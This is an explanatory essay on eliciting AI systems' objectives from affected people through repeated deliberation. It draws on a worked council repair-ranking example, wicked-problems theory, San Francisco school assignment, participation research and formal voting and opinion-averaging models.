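# Eliciting the objectives of AI systems from the people they affect through repeated deliberation

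## What it means to draw an AI system's objectives from the people it affects

An AI system's objective is whatever its makers built it to achieve, written as a score, a reward, a ranking rule or a text of principles. A small group at the company or agency behind the system usually chooses it. The affected public, meaning everyone whose life the system changes whether or not they use it, mostly has no say in that choice. Researchers in political theory, design and machine learning have looked for ways to give the public a say. One method brings some of the affected people together repeatedly to discuss what the system should aim at, see a draft of the objective, watch what the system does under it, and send the draft back for changes.

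Before anyone can choose an AI system's objective, someone has to define the problem by deciding what the system is for, whom it serves and which options it chooses among. The people affected can debate this definition in the same meetings where they discuss the objective, if the organisers allow it.

### Where the objective sits

In the simplest systems, the objective is a formula that the program uses to score every option and pick the highest. Social media feeds use a formula with more terms. A model predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it or ask to see less of it, and a ranking rule multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results, so whoever edits the weights is changing the objective. Twitter published its formula in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points to the high weight on predicted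 negative feedback, such as a user marking a tweet "not interested", and adds that platforms change these weights often.

A reward is harder to inspect. During training, a program gives each of the model's outputs a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The finished model contains no line where an outsider could look up how much accuracy its makers gave up for safety. Developers of large language models often also train the model to follow a written set of principles, called a constitution or specification. Members of the public have helped write a few of these.

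The tests a system must pass before release can also become part of its objectives. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, map the points in development where collective input could enter, including the thresholds for release. Their example is a filter for job applications that people would accept only if it showed sufficiently low bias. If developers keep reworking the filter until it passes, they are building it partly to meet that threshold.

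Where an objective is specified affects how soon a group that meets repeatedly can see the results of its decisions. Staff can change a weight in a formula and rerun it during a break in a meeting, but changing a reward or a constitution normally requires more training, so participants wait longer.

None of these forms follows directly from a goal that ordinary people would recognise. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes data scientists turning loose aims into a variable that a model can predict, and sometimes answering a different question from the one that prompted the work. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a bank wants creditworthy borrowers, but the model predicts the chance of a missed loan payment. In another example from that paper, about pupils at risk of not graduating from high school, somebody must choose whether to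 make the predictions about 7th, 9th or 11th graders. These seemingly technical choices also settle questions that borrowers or pupils could reasonably want to argue about.

### A council's repair list

An invented example makes this easier to follow. A council owns a stock of homes and can't do every repair at once, so a program ranks the requests by this formula:

score = severity − 0.5 × cost

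Each request's score is its severity, as rated by an inspector, minus 0.5 times its cost in fixed units. Request A has severity 8 and cost 10, so it scores 3. Request B has severity 5 and cost 2, so it scores 4 and goes first. The weight of 0.5 means that two extra units of cost cancel one point of severity, and nobody has asked the tenants whether that trade-off is right.

The council could post a form to every tenant and ask for a preferred weight. This is preference elicitation, which means collecting people's existing choices or ratings without discussion among them. Tenants would give different answers, so the council would also need aggregation, a rule such as a vote or an average that turns many judgments into one. For numerical thresholds, Bachmann and colleagues suggest procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of outliers and of people who exaggerate tactically.

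Or the council could bring tenants together to deliberate. Deliberation is discussion in which participants give reasons, hear others and may change their minds before deciding. Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, the introduction to an Oxford handbook, use a less demanding definition, on which people need only communicate with each other and weigh their preferences, values and interests on a matter of common concern. They chose it so that bad deliberation would still count as deliberation. They also report that theorists have widened what counts as a reason to include testimony and stories, which people with less formal education may find easier to use than abstract argument. On this wider view, a tenant's account of washing a child at the kitchen sink for three weeks counts as a reason for the group to weigh.

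Deliberation doesn't replace aggregation. Bächtiger and colleagues write that people in established democracies usually talk first, which helps them see what the vote is about, and then vote if conflict remains.

The form is cheap and reaches every tenant, while a meeting might reach twenty. But it leaves things out, and the best-documented case of this problem comes from San Francisco's schools. From 2011, families there ranked the schools they wanted, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy those rankings as far as capacity allowed. By 2018 the school board had voted to redesign the system. For *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) interviewed parents and read the district's policy documents to find out what had gone wrong. Parents had 72 elementary schools to choose from, and some didn't have the time to form a ranking. They relied on their friends'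 opinions, and white, well-off parents said their peers strongly preferred the same few schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated.

The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted the district to build strong programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods so that children could attend a good school without leaving their neighbourhoods, but the ranking form had no place to write that.

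Robertson and Salehi still think elicited preferences are useful, especially where the people involved have roughly equal power and resources. They suggest asking people about a system's parameters, such as whether siblings or neighbours should get priority, as well as its outputs. They also suggest letting families discuss which school factors the form should list. Their case covers one district and has no comparison group of families who deliberated, so it is much better evidence about how rankings fail than about whether discussion would have worked.

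Meetings, like forms, rely on what people say they want. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024) notes that preferences are mental states that nobody can measure directly, and that people may misstate them for strategic reasons or to look good. A tenant may find it harder to admit a selfish preference in front of neighbours than on paper.

### One round, step by step

A round is one pass in which participants see a draft or a system's behaviour, respond to it, and receive a revised version. Organisers run rounds differently, but a full round has six steps.

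1. Brief. Staff explain what the system does now, what data it uses and what limits apply. The tenants see the formula, the repair budget and some past requests.
2. Discuss. Participants say what they think the system should do and why, and question each other and the staff.
3. Draft. Somebody turns the discussion into a change that the system can run, such as a new weight or a reworded principle.
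4. Test. Staff run the old and new versions on the same cases and show participants what moved.
5. Object. Participants pick out results that look wrong and explain what is wrong with them.
6. Revise. The group changes the draft, and votes if it still disagrees. The revised version opens the next round.

Testing has shaped at least one real decision. In 2014 a doctoral candidate, Matt Kasman, simulated a proposed change to San Francisco's school priorities and showed that it would hinder equal access. Robertson and Salehi report that the results influenced policymakers' decision to reject the proposal. Kasman presented the simulations to district officials, but families had no such tool.

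Most projects that involve people in designing AI consult them only once. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI, and only 18 described meeting the same participants more than once.

### What three rounds can change

Suppose the council's tenants meet three times. In the first round, several of them argue that the program favours cheap jobs too much, and the group cuts the weight on cost from 0.5 to 0.3. Request A now scores 5 and request B scores 4.4, which reverses their order.

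Repair A ranks above repair B when 8 − 10w is larger than 5 − 2w, where w is the weight, which is true for any w below 0.375. Tenants who wanted weights of 0.1 and 0.35 therefore agreed about which of these two repairs should come first, while a tenant who wanted 0.4 would have sent the crew to the other home, despite being close to the tenant at 0.35. People can discover this in the test step, but a form that collected only a number would have hidden it.

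In round two the tenants discuss the severity rating. The inspector scores how bad a fault looks on the day of the visit, but some tenants have spent weeks in homes they could barely live in because of faults that looked minor. The group replaces the rating with the number of days the home is unusable. This changes what the program measures, which adjusting the old weight could not have done. It also undoes part of round one, because the 0.3 weighed cost against severity points, and nobody has yet said how to weigh cost against days.

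In round three, somebody compares the requests and notices that most of them trace back to one faulty boiler model. The tenants had come to improve the order of repairs, but they now reject that question and want the council to replace the boilers. The program can't give that answer however its terms are weighted, because it only ranks requests from individual homes. The council could add "replace every boiler of this model" to the list, but the cost term would probably rank it near the bottom, and adding it would change the set of options the program chooses from. Planners call questions that change like this during discussion wicked problems.

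In the example, a round can change three things. Weights are how much each consideration counts. Criteria are the considerations and how the system measures them. The problem definition is what there is to decide, for whom, and among which options. Machine-learning researchers often use "problem formulation" to cover both criteria and problem definition, and the two do overlap. For instance, a new criterion that counts unusable days leaves out a tenant whose flat is cold and damp but habitable, so adopting it also changes whom the list serves. The distinction is still useful because an organiser can invite a lively argument about weights while keeping the criteria and the problem definition fixed.

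Published projects suggest that participants seldom get to influence an AI system's objectives. All 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let participants shape the user interface, but only 8 let them influence the type of model and its features, the objective or loss function (the quantity that training minimises), or the decision thresholds. The number that involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose was also 8. None let participants rule out AI altogether, partly because the reviewers had selected papers about designing AI systems. For each study, the following sections examine whether participants could change the weights, the criteria or the problem definition.

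### Being consulted and having power to decide

Who decides is a separate question from what is open for discussion. The standard account of the difference is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had advised the US government's Model Cities programme for poor neighbourhoods on citizen participation, and she arranged the practices she had seen on eight rungs. She counted the bottom two (manipulation and therapy) as no participation. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people can hear, speak and, at placation, advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents gain real power only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control). In Philadelphia, which reached partnership, a residents' organisation won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, and the city's planning agency could not send a plan to the city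 council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. Even then, the council kept the final veto under federal law. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and thought that real programmes might need 150 rungs.

In a Denver case from the same article, residents changed how planners defined a problem without having any formal power. The planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents answered that those shops also gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. Both sides agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions. Arnstein discusses the case under consultation, so the change depended on the planners' willingness to listen. The invented council could instead give its tenants a binding vote on the cost weight alone, which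 would be formal power without a say in how the problem is defined.

Arnstein also describes surveys in which poor mothers put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists. Most did not know their options, and she suspects they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. A binding vote would have had the same problem if no one had first told the mothers their options.

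Some tenants will never come to a meeting, so others will have to speak for them. A representative can act as a delegate, saying what the represented party would say, or as a trustee, saying what she judges to be good for that party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* treats the demands of these two roles as contradictory. For example, a neighbour might speak for a tenant in hospital who hates the idea of moving out during repairs. As a delegate she opposes a long repair, but as a trustee she may support it because the damp is making him ill.

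*Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which a participant trained a model of their own preferences to vote for them on how to allocate resources. The model was to keep voting for an unspecified time, even if the participant's preferences changed.

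## Why the problem itself has to be argued out

The tenants in the housing example set out to improve the order of repairs and ended up rejecting the question. Rittel and Webber (1973), a professor of design and a professor of city planning at Berkeley, thought nearly all public policy questions were like this. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, they called them wicked problems and contrasted them with tame ones. Solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves is tame because the solver knows what would count as an answer. Deciding where to put a freeway is wicked. They used "wicked" to mean tricky, or vicious as in a vicious circle, rather than ill-intentioned.

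When Rittel and Webber wrote, Americans were protesting against highways, redevelopment projects and school programmes that professionals had planned for them. They thought the professions had done well at paving streets and laying sewers, when most people agreed on what they needed. But planners had then applied the same methods to questions where groups wanted different things.

### What makes a problem wicked

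Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems. The most important one for choosing an objective is that nobody can state the problem completely before starting to solve it. Suppose an agency wants to reduce poverty. If it blames a weak economy, it will look for ways to create jobs. If it blames a lack of skills, it will look at the schools and have to ask what is wrong with them. Each diagnosis points to a remedy, so the agency can't finish describing the problem before it starts considering solutions.

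In his 1971 lecture *On the Planning Crisis*, Rittel imagined locking someone up with a written problem about a new product. The man soon comes out with questions. Once he has decided to buy five machines, for instance, he needs to know whether the third floor can carry them, and whoever wrote the brief had no reason to mention floors. Similarly, people discussing an AI system need to see a draft early, because many of their questions won't occur to them until they do.

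An objective can be better or worse, but not true or false. A developer can prove that a program finds the highest-scoring option, but nobody can check whether the scoring is correct the way chemists check the formula of a compound. People judge the objective by their own interests and values, and no rule settles whose judgement counts. The work also has no definite end, because people can always try to improve the objective.

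Each wicked problem may also be a symptom of another problem. People can explain street crime by too few police, weak laws or a lack of opportunity, and each explanation leads to a different plan. Rittel and Webber warn that fixing a problem at too low a level can make the higher-level problem harder to deal with. They add that members of an organisation tend to see problems on a level below their own, so a police chief asked about the problems of the police will probably request better hardware.

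All of this applies to optimisation, because an optimising program needs a set of options, some constraints and a measure of performance, and Rittel and Webber call setting these up the wicked part of the job. Even a constraint that looks physical can depend on a decision. In Rittel's example, a company moves prefabricated building parts by truck, and the lowest underpass in the area limits how tall they can be. The company could raise the underpass or carry the parts over it by helicopter, so if it treats the height limit as fixed, it has decided that neither is worth doing.

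### The planning system they rejected

Many planners of the time imagined an ideal system of government that would continuously search for goals, identify problems, forecast changes, invent and simulate strategies, monitor the public's condition and use the results to correct errors. Rittel and Webber thought nobody could build such a system and doubted that it was desirable. They considered forecasting theory too weak and human intelligence too limited. Different groups also had different objectives, so the system would have no single set of aims to pursue, and no theory identified the best distribution of income or opportunity for a whole society.

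Rittel and Webber proposed that planners treat planning as an argument, in which the participants make and criticise judgements and gradually form a picture of the problem and the solution together. Rittel's lecture gives the example of choosing a site for a factory. Somebody may object that the group should first discuss whether to build a factory at all. If the group decides to build, it argues about the site, and then about whether the factory should have one storey or two. Rittel wanted the people affected to be present because every step contains a judgement about what ought to be done, and nobody can recover those judgements from the finished plan. He expected such discussion to produce understanding more reliably than it produces agreement.

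AI may weaken the 1973 objections that concern ability. In the blog post *can AI solve "wicked problems"?*, Levine observes that many people now imagine AI working much as the old planning system would have. He divides the difficulties into knowledge, moral choice and the right to decide. A large enough language model might help with knowledge, for instance by modelling how a school system interacts with the rest of society. When he asked ChatGPT and Claude whether AI could resolve wicked problems, both answered, in effect, that it could not or should not.

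Levine doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks the developers chose that answer and could choose another. He compares AI to social institutions such as markets and scientific disciplines, which also turn vast numbers of human inputs into answers. On this view, people will be able to ask AI to settle wicked problems, and they may accept its answers because they are instant and inexpensive, and because people's own answers aren't clearly better. People would then no longer make these decisions themselves, and Levine considers making them valuable in itself.

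He only asked two chatbots a question, but his argument doesn't depend on that test. The argument is also more durable than Rittel's 1971 claim that a computer might help generate options but could not help judge them, since language models now rank options and give reasons on request. Even a better adviser would still face the difficulty Rittel and Webber described, that groups disagree about what is good and have no neutral standard to appeal to.

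### Discussion can be repeated more easily than deployment

One of Rittel and Webber's ten properties of wicked problems seems to be an argument against working in rounds. They call every solution a "one-shot operation". A city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it, and the effects of an experimental curriculum follow pupils into adult life. If every attempt has lasting consequences, it is hard to see how a group could try a solution, look at the result and revise it.

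They make this claim about implemented solutions. A group can redraft an admissions rule ten times without sending any child to a different school. But Rittel points out that tracing a plan's consequences takes time, labour and money, so a group also has to decide how much tracing is worthwhile.

Rittel and Webber also limit their claim that every trial counts to actions that are effectively irreversible and have long-lasting consequences. AI systems vary widely in how far they meet this condition. A social media company can restore last week's ranking weights, but it can't undo what the new ones led people to believe or buy. San Francisco had used its school assignment algorithm for about seven years when the school board voted to redesign it. Restoring the old rule would not have changed where children had already gone to school.

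Simulation is a less risky way to test a system before release. One such test led San Francisco to reject a change to its school priorities. Rittel accepted that planners can simulate consequences to a certain extent, but rerunning last year's applications under a new rule doesn't show whether families would move house to benefit from it. Where a system's effects are hard to reverse, this limit is a good reason to hold most of the rounds of deliberation before release and to make the first release small.

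Rittel and Webber noticed another reason to argue early. Computerising an administrative process can make it cheaper and easier to run, but tends to reinforce the way the organisation already works and make it harder to change. The people who control the new information gain power, and that power may deter later changes to their roles.

### Three kinds of vagueness

Some AI researchers hope to avoid much of this argument by having machines learn what people value. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone is not enough for this. They start from vagueness, the lack of a clear boundary around a concept. The standard example is a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time. When does it stop being a heap? Philosophers give three main answers, and Dobbe and colleagues connect each to a kind of feedback that AI researchers and critics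 favour, and to a stage of design.

| Account of vagueness | Why the boundary of the heap is unclear | Favoured feedback | Design stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | An exact number of grains exists, but nobody knows it | Learning preferences from behaviour | Featurization: choosing what the model represents |
| Semantic indeterminism | Communities use the word differently | Checking whether outcomes are equitable | Optimization: setting criteria and tuning the model to them |
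| Ontic incomparabilism | Even complete knowledge would not settle it | Refusing the system | Integration: putting the system to use and overseeing it |

School assignment can illustrate all three. Designers may not know which schools teach well, and better data would help them. Families may mean different things by a good school, which data won't settle. And a family may know everything about two schools, one academically stronger and one closer to home, and still be unable to say that either is better or that they are equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par" and the choice between them a "hard choice". Dobbe and colleagues extend her idea from one person to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power.

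At each stage, developers face a dilemma that they should discuss with the people affected. In featurization, they can leave out something that matters or represent it badly. In optimization, a system can meet its specification and still behave badly where people use it. In integration, people need to be able both to leave the system and to change it from within. The stages match the kinds of vagueness only loosely, since a dispute about what "good school" means will start as soon as somebody picks the model's inputs. Dobbe and colleagues expect developers to return to the original specification as new disputes appear, rather than treat the stages as a linear checklist.

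The case against a purely mathematical solution depends on the difference between uncertainty, where the right objective exists but is unknown, and indeterminacy, where it has yet to be settled. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what these are, and learn about them from human behaviour. This approach treats the right objective as uncertain. If people have not yet formed a shared standard, watching them for longer won't reveal one. Collecting enough data on their behaviour may also require surveillance that they would reject.

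A defender of formal methods could reply that a program can handle moral disagreement too, by weighing rival moral theories and choosing the option that does best across them. Dobbe and colleagues discuss work of this kind by the philosopher William MacAskill. It assumes that one option is always better than, worse than or equal to another, which Chang denies. Developers could still implement such a rule. *Hard Choices* shows that somebody has to choose the rule, but not how well a particular rule would work. Dobbe and colleagues did not test their conceptual framework on a real project.

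A group could specify an objective well and still have something to argue about. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) borrows a model from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. An AI system can fail its principals because its objective is wrong or because they can't see what it is doing. It can also perform well and openly for one group of principals while leaving another worse off. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to keep managing these conflicts and should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what has to be given up to achieve that.

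### When the complaint is about the options

San Francisco's school district treated a wicked problem as a tame one. Its algorithm assigned students using families' ranked lists, with priority categories and a lottery to decide who got into oversubscribed schools. Robertson and Salehi identify three assumptions behind this design: that people have fixed preferences over the available options, that these preferences capture everything relevant about their needs and values, and that some way of combining them produces the best outcome for the group.

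The first assumption fits badly with how parents made their lists. Many struggled to form a ranking and then firmly defended it as the best reflection of their child's interests. Preferences can also change while someone is collecting them. A practitioner told Delgado and colleagues about people who compared pairs of options to help set priorities for a resource allocation system. Someone might at first care only about getting resources nearby, and later wonder whether poverty and income should count. The comparisons themselves seem to have prompted this, so the case is evidence against fixed preferences, but it doesn't show that people need discussion to change them.

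The second assumption fails when people object to the options themselves. The African American Parent Advisory Council demanded better local programmes, which parents could not ask for by ranking the existing schools. A ranking also leaves out parents' reasons. A parent might put a nearby school first because she likes it, or because she has no car and no school bus runs to the one she would prefer, and the district would receive the same list either way. Robertson and Salehi describe this using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for what dissatisfied members of an organisation can do: voice, loyalty and exit. Families had a little voice, because they could say which schools they preferred but not why. They had to be loyal to the existing schools unless they could afford to leave for a private one.

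Combining the lists caused another problem. The district gave priority to children from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those eligible got their first choice. Many still enrolled in under-served schools because some families could not travel to a high-performing school or did not want to. The algorithm worked as designed, but the district was still far from the equal access it wanted. A follow-up paper, *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), attributes this to the designers having assumed away unequal information, limited resources and distrust.

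Public meetings would not have fixed this if the district had only invited families to discuss the order of the priority categories. Families could have changed the weights and perhaps the criteria, but the council's demand was about how the problem was defined.

### A public forms around a problem

If participants can redefine the problem, organisers can't be sure at the start whom to invite. Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, propose an approach that takes this into account. Their example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Officials may care most about its overall accuracy, while defendants may care more about how often it wrongly labels someone a future offender. Shen and colleagues would have each group explain what it cares about and why, whether or not the groups end up agreeing, rather than start by looking for the correct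 measure of fairness or taking a majority vote. Participants could write a policy proposal together, and researchers could compare their views before and after. This is a position paper, so it contains no trial of the method.

The plural "publics" reflects the idea that society contains many competing groups, and that they form around issues. Shen and colleagues take the idea that groups form around issues from the American philosopher John Dewey. *The public and its problems* (Dewey, 1927) starts with a conversation between two people. It is private as long as its effects stay between them, but becomes public if, for example, they are merchants planning to monopolise a market. Dewey defines the public as everyone affected so much by the indirect consequences of other people's dealings that those consequences need systematic control. In his example of a blood feud, a quarrel between two people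 draws in their families for generations, until those who suffer from it see what it is doing to them and set up ways to contain it.

Dewey's public is narrower than the affected public discussed here, which also includes a system's direct users. His account adds that a public needs to recognise the consequences before it can act on them. People whom an algorithm has ranked low without their knowledge may share a problem for years and never meet. Dewey thought new technology regularly creates publics like this, and that they stay unorganised because existing political institutions suit an older public and obstruct the new one.

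The list of participants may therefore need to change between rounds. While San Francisco was asking how to assign school places, the obvious people to invite were the families applying. If the discussion had moved to funding new programmes, teachers and other local residents would have had a stake too. A second version of a system can also harm people whom the first did not. Keeping the same group throughout makes it easier for participants to learn from one round to the next, but that group was chosen to fit the first definition of the problem. Newcomers, however, may want to reopen questions the others have settled. Dobbe and colleagues treat this as a separate dilemma between including enough people to make a decision legitimate and reaching one that developers can carry out.

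### How much to argue about, for how long, and with whom

Engineers can fairly object that many of their problems are well defined. Rittel credited systems analysis with spectacular successes, including NASA's missions. But he thought the method suited places such as the military, where a strong authority makes the decisions. This suggests that some problems look tame because one party has the power to define them. Still, his claim that "all our problems are wicked" goes further than his argument supports. Making a program return the same results faster, for example, rarely needs public discussion. A sensible test for whether a problem needs it is whether anyone affected would dispute the criterion for success if they understood it.

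People could also go on redefining the problem forever. Rittel and Webber accept that a wicked problem has no natural stopping point, and say that planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. They also see a drawback in moving to ever deeper problems, which are more general and so harder to do anything about. A school district that concludes that the real issue is inequality still has to place its pupils in September. Dobbe and colleagues propose that, before release, developers and the people affected settle only the disputes that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and leave the others open for people to raise as they use it. If people still disagree about what the model should represent, Dobbe and colleagues want to keep the option of not building it. Somebody still has to decide which disputes can wait, and whoever does has a good deal of control over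 the result.

Rittel argues that wicked problems involve a "symmetry of ignorance", meaning that the relevant knowledge is spread over many people, those affected often have the best of it, and nobody knows better because of a degree or title. This is his reply to the objection that experts may see a problem more clearly than the people who live with it. He would still keep the planner as a teacher and a "midwife of problems". Rittel and Webber add that experts are also players in a political game, with their own vision of what is good.

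These replies are convincing about values but much less so about consequences. San Francisco's officials relied on Matt Kasman's simulation to answer the factual question of whether giving local children priority would reduce access for others. The people affected can also share a prejudice, as the well-off parents who all preferred the same few schools may have done. But experts miss facts that are obvious to others, as the planners in Denver did. Robertson and Salehi's proposal uses the knowledge of both groups. They want families to be able to direct such simulations and interpret the results themselves. This would require public data, a shared vocabulary for discussing the technical limits, and help with transport and childcare.

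## Formal models and simulations of repeated rounds

A group that has narrowed the options to a few candidate objectives still has to choose one, and more rounds of discussion don't guarantee that it will. Researchers have used mathematical models and simulations to work out when repeated discussion settles a disagreement and when it leads people to agree on something worse. The models leave out most of what happens in a real meeting, but their assumptions are explicit, so a reader can trace a result to the assumption that produced it.

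### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose three of the council's tenants are choosing an objective for the repair program. It could do the cheapest repairs first, do the most severe first, or use a formula that balances cost and severity.

| Tenant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cheapest | Balanced | Most severe |
| Ben | Balanced | Most severe | Cheapest |
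| Cara | Most severe | Cheapest | Balanced |

Cara puts the balanced formula last because she thinks no tenant could check what it was doing. Each tenant's ranking is consistent, but the group's majority preferences form a loop. Ana and Cara prefer cheapest to balanced, Ana and Ben prefer balanced to most severe, and Ben and Cara prefer most severe to cheapest. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

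If each round compares the current draft with a rival, the tenants can go on revising forever, because two of them will always prefer some rival. If the chair allows only two votes, their order decides the result. If the first vote is between cheapest and balanced, cheapest wins and then loses to most severe. If the first vote is between balanced and most severe, balanced wins and then loses to cheapest. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) warn in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* that whoever sets the agenda can exploit this.

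The philosopher Christian List points out that the group doesn't need unanimity to end the cycle. Suppose staff show Cara how they could publish the balanced formula for tenants to check. She still wants the most severe repairs first, but now ranks balanced second and cheapest last. If the options are placed on a line from cheapest through balanced to most severe, each tenant now has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Balanced now beats cheapest with the votes of Ben and Cara, and beats most severe with the votes of Ana and Ben.

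The economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948. If an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences along the same line, the median person's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. The median person prefers it to any option on its left, and so does everyone whose favourite lies further right. Together they form a majority. The same argument works for options on its right.

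Once people order the options along a shared dimension, they can choose quickly. *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024) analyses a procedure in which randomly chosen members make proposals and the group votes by majority over several rounds. The procedure reaches the majority winner in two rounds if people's favourites are spread symmetrically enough, or if the starting rule or the first proposer is not extreme. The proof assumes that preferences are single-peaked and that everybody knows how the favourites are spread. Real groups may need most of their rounds to meet these conditions.

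### Does discussion give people a shared dimension?

List and colleagues tested this with data from nine Deliberative Polls on thirteen issues. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants then spend a weekend in randomly assigned small groups and question panels of competing experts. At the end, they answer the original questions again. The issues included electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy, Australia's head of state, and an airport and the sharing of property-tax revenue in New Haven, Connecticut.

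For each issue, the researchers calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted on a single line. This share rose by an average of 10 percentage points over the weekend, but the change depended heavily on how much public attention the issue had already received.

| Earlier public attention | Number of issues | Average change in the share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +14.1 |
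| Moderate | 3 | +11.6 |
| High | 3 | −0.6 |

The biggest rise was on revenue sharing in New Haven, from 51.5% to 80.3%. The options there had an obvious order, from no sharing to compulsory sharing. Learning also seems to have mattered. Where the researchers had enough quiz questions to compare participants, the share rose by 14.7 points among those who finished the weekend knowing more and by 5.2 points among the rest.

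Participants did not generally come to agree on a favourite. Their first choices became more concentrated for only four of the thirteen issues. More often, they came to see what they disagreed about.

Most of this evidence compares the same people before and after discussion, so something else could have changed their rankings. The New Haven deliberation is a better test, because half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. In each half, the rise on revenue sharing came largely or entirely while that half was discussing it.

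The polls show that deliberation made rankings more orderly, which makes cycles less likely. They don't show deliberation ending a cycle, because all thirteen issues already had a majority winner before the weekend began. The result is still encouraging for AI objectives, since few people have a settled view on how much weight a repair formula should give to cost.

A shared dimension can also exclude people. The position of the tenant who wants the council to replace all the faulty boilers can't be placed on a line from cheapest to most severe. An organiser could get consistent votes by choosing the line in advance, but would then also be deciding how the problem is defined.

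Simulated deliberation gives worse results when participants are stubborn. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) found that participants strongly biased towards their own opinions tended to create incoherent group preferences by deliberating.

### Averaging towards agreement

When the question is a number, such as the cost weight, people can also meet in the middle. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described how committee members might reach agreement by pooling their opinions. In his model, each person's new opinion is an average of everyone's opinions from the previous round:

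x(t+1) = Wx(t)

Here x(t) is the list of opinions after t rounds. Each row of the table W shows how much one participant trusts each member of the group, including herself. The numbers in a row add up to 1.

Three tenants might want cost weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If each trusts all three equally, they all reach 0.5 after one round. In a variant of this example, the third tenant refuses to move while the other two still average all three values each round.

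| Round | First tenant | Second tenant | Third tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The gap shrinks by a third in every round after the first, so with enough rounds the other two get arbitrarily close to 0.8. If the tenant who wanted 0.2 had been the stubborn one, all three would have ended at 0.2. The order of requests A and B reverses below 0.375, so the program would then have sent the crew to repair A first.

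Milder differences in trust also change the outcome. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, explains how to calculate each person's long-run influence. The influences, s, add up to 1 and stay the same when multiplied by the trust table, W (s = sW). In his example, the first person trusts all three equally, the second splits her trust equally between herself and the first, and the third puts three-quarters on herself and a quarter on the second. Their influences are 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11. If the tenants had these influences, their final weight would be about 0.53.

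Opinions don't always converge. If two people start with opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 and completely adopt each other's view in every round, they will swap those opinions forever. According to Wolitzky, agreement is guaranteed if everyone listens to everyone else, directly or through other people, and at least one person puts some trust in her own opinion.

Even then, the agreed answer may be wrong. Wolitzky shows that the consensus of a large group approaches the truth if the starting opinions are independent, unbiased estimates of it and nobody keeps a large influence. A group estimating the price of a boiler might meet those conditions. But a cost weight has no true value to estimate. Rittel and Webber argued that objectives are better or worse rather than true or false. If the tenants agree on 0.8, the council cannot conclude that 0.8 is a good weight, because a single stubborn tenant could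 have brought about the agreement.

*Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) extends DeGroot's model so that participants also average their beliefs about where each option stands on the issues. In simulations, this version can reduce cycles and bring preferences closer to single-peaked. Sahrani also compared the basic model with opinion changes recorded in America in One Room, a deliberative experiment. Giving better-informed participants more influence did not produce the best match, which suggests that knowing more doesn't necessarily make people more persuasive.

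### When discussion takes a group the wrong way

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that deliberation carries a different danger, which is that members of a group tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. In a group of like-minded people, most of the arguments anyone hears support the side they started on. DeGroot's model can't represent people becoming more extreme than anyone was at the start, because an average never falls outside the range of the numbers that went into it. For example, tenants who begin between 0.2 and 0.4 might well talk each other down to 0.1, but the model can't produce that result.

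Defenders of deliberation reply that the result depends on how organisers run the discussion. Deliberative Polls select people at random and assign them to groups at random, so participants are less likely to meet only people who agree with them. Moderators try to stop anyone from dominating and to make sure all sides are heard. In List and colleagues' polls, first choices usually became more spread out, so participants weren't simply converging on one option. This is only indirect evidence against polarisation, because the measure counts first choices and doesn't capture how extreme they are.

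*You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) cites research on both sides, including several works that report less polarisation after deliberation. An AI company that invited only its most enthusiastic users and let them talk without a moderator would be much closer to Sunstein's conditions than to those of a Deliberative Poll.

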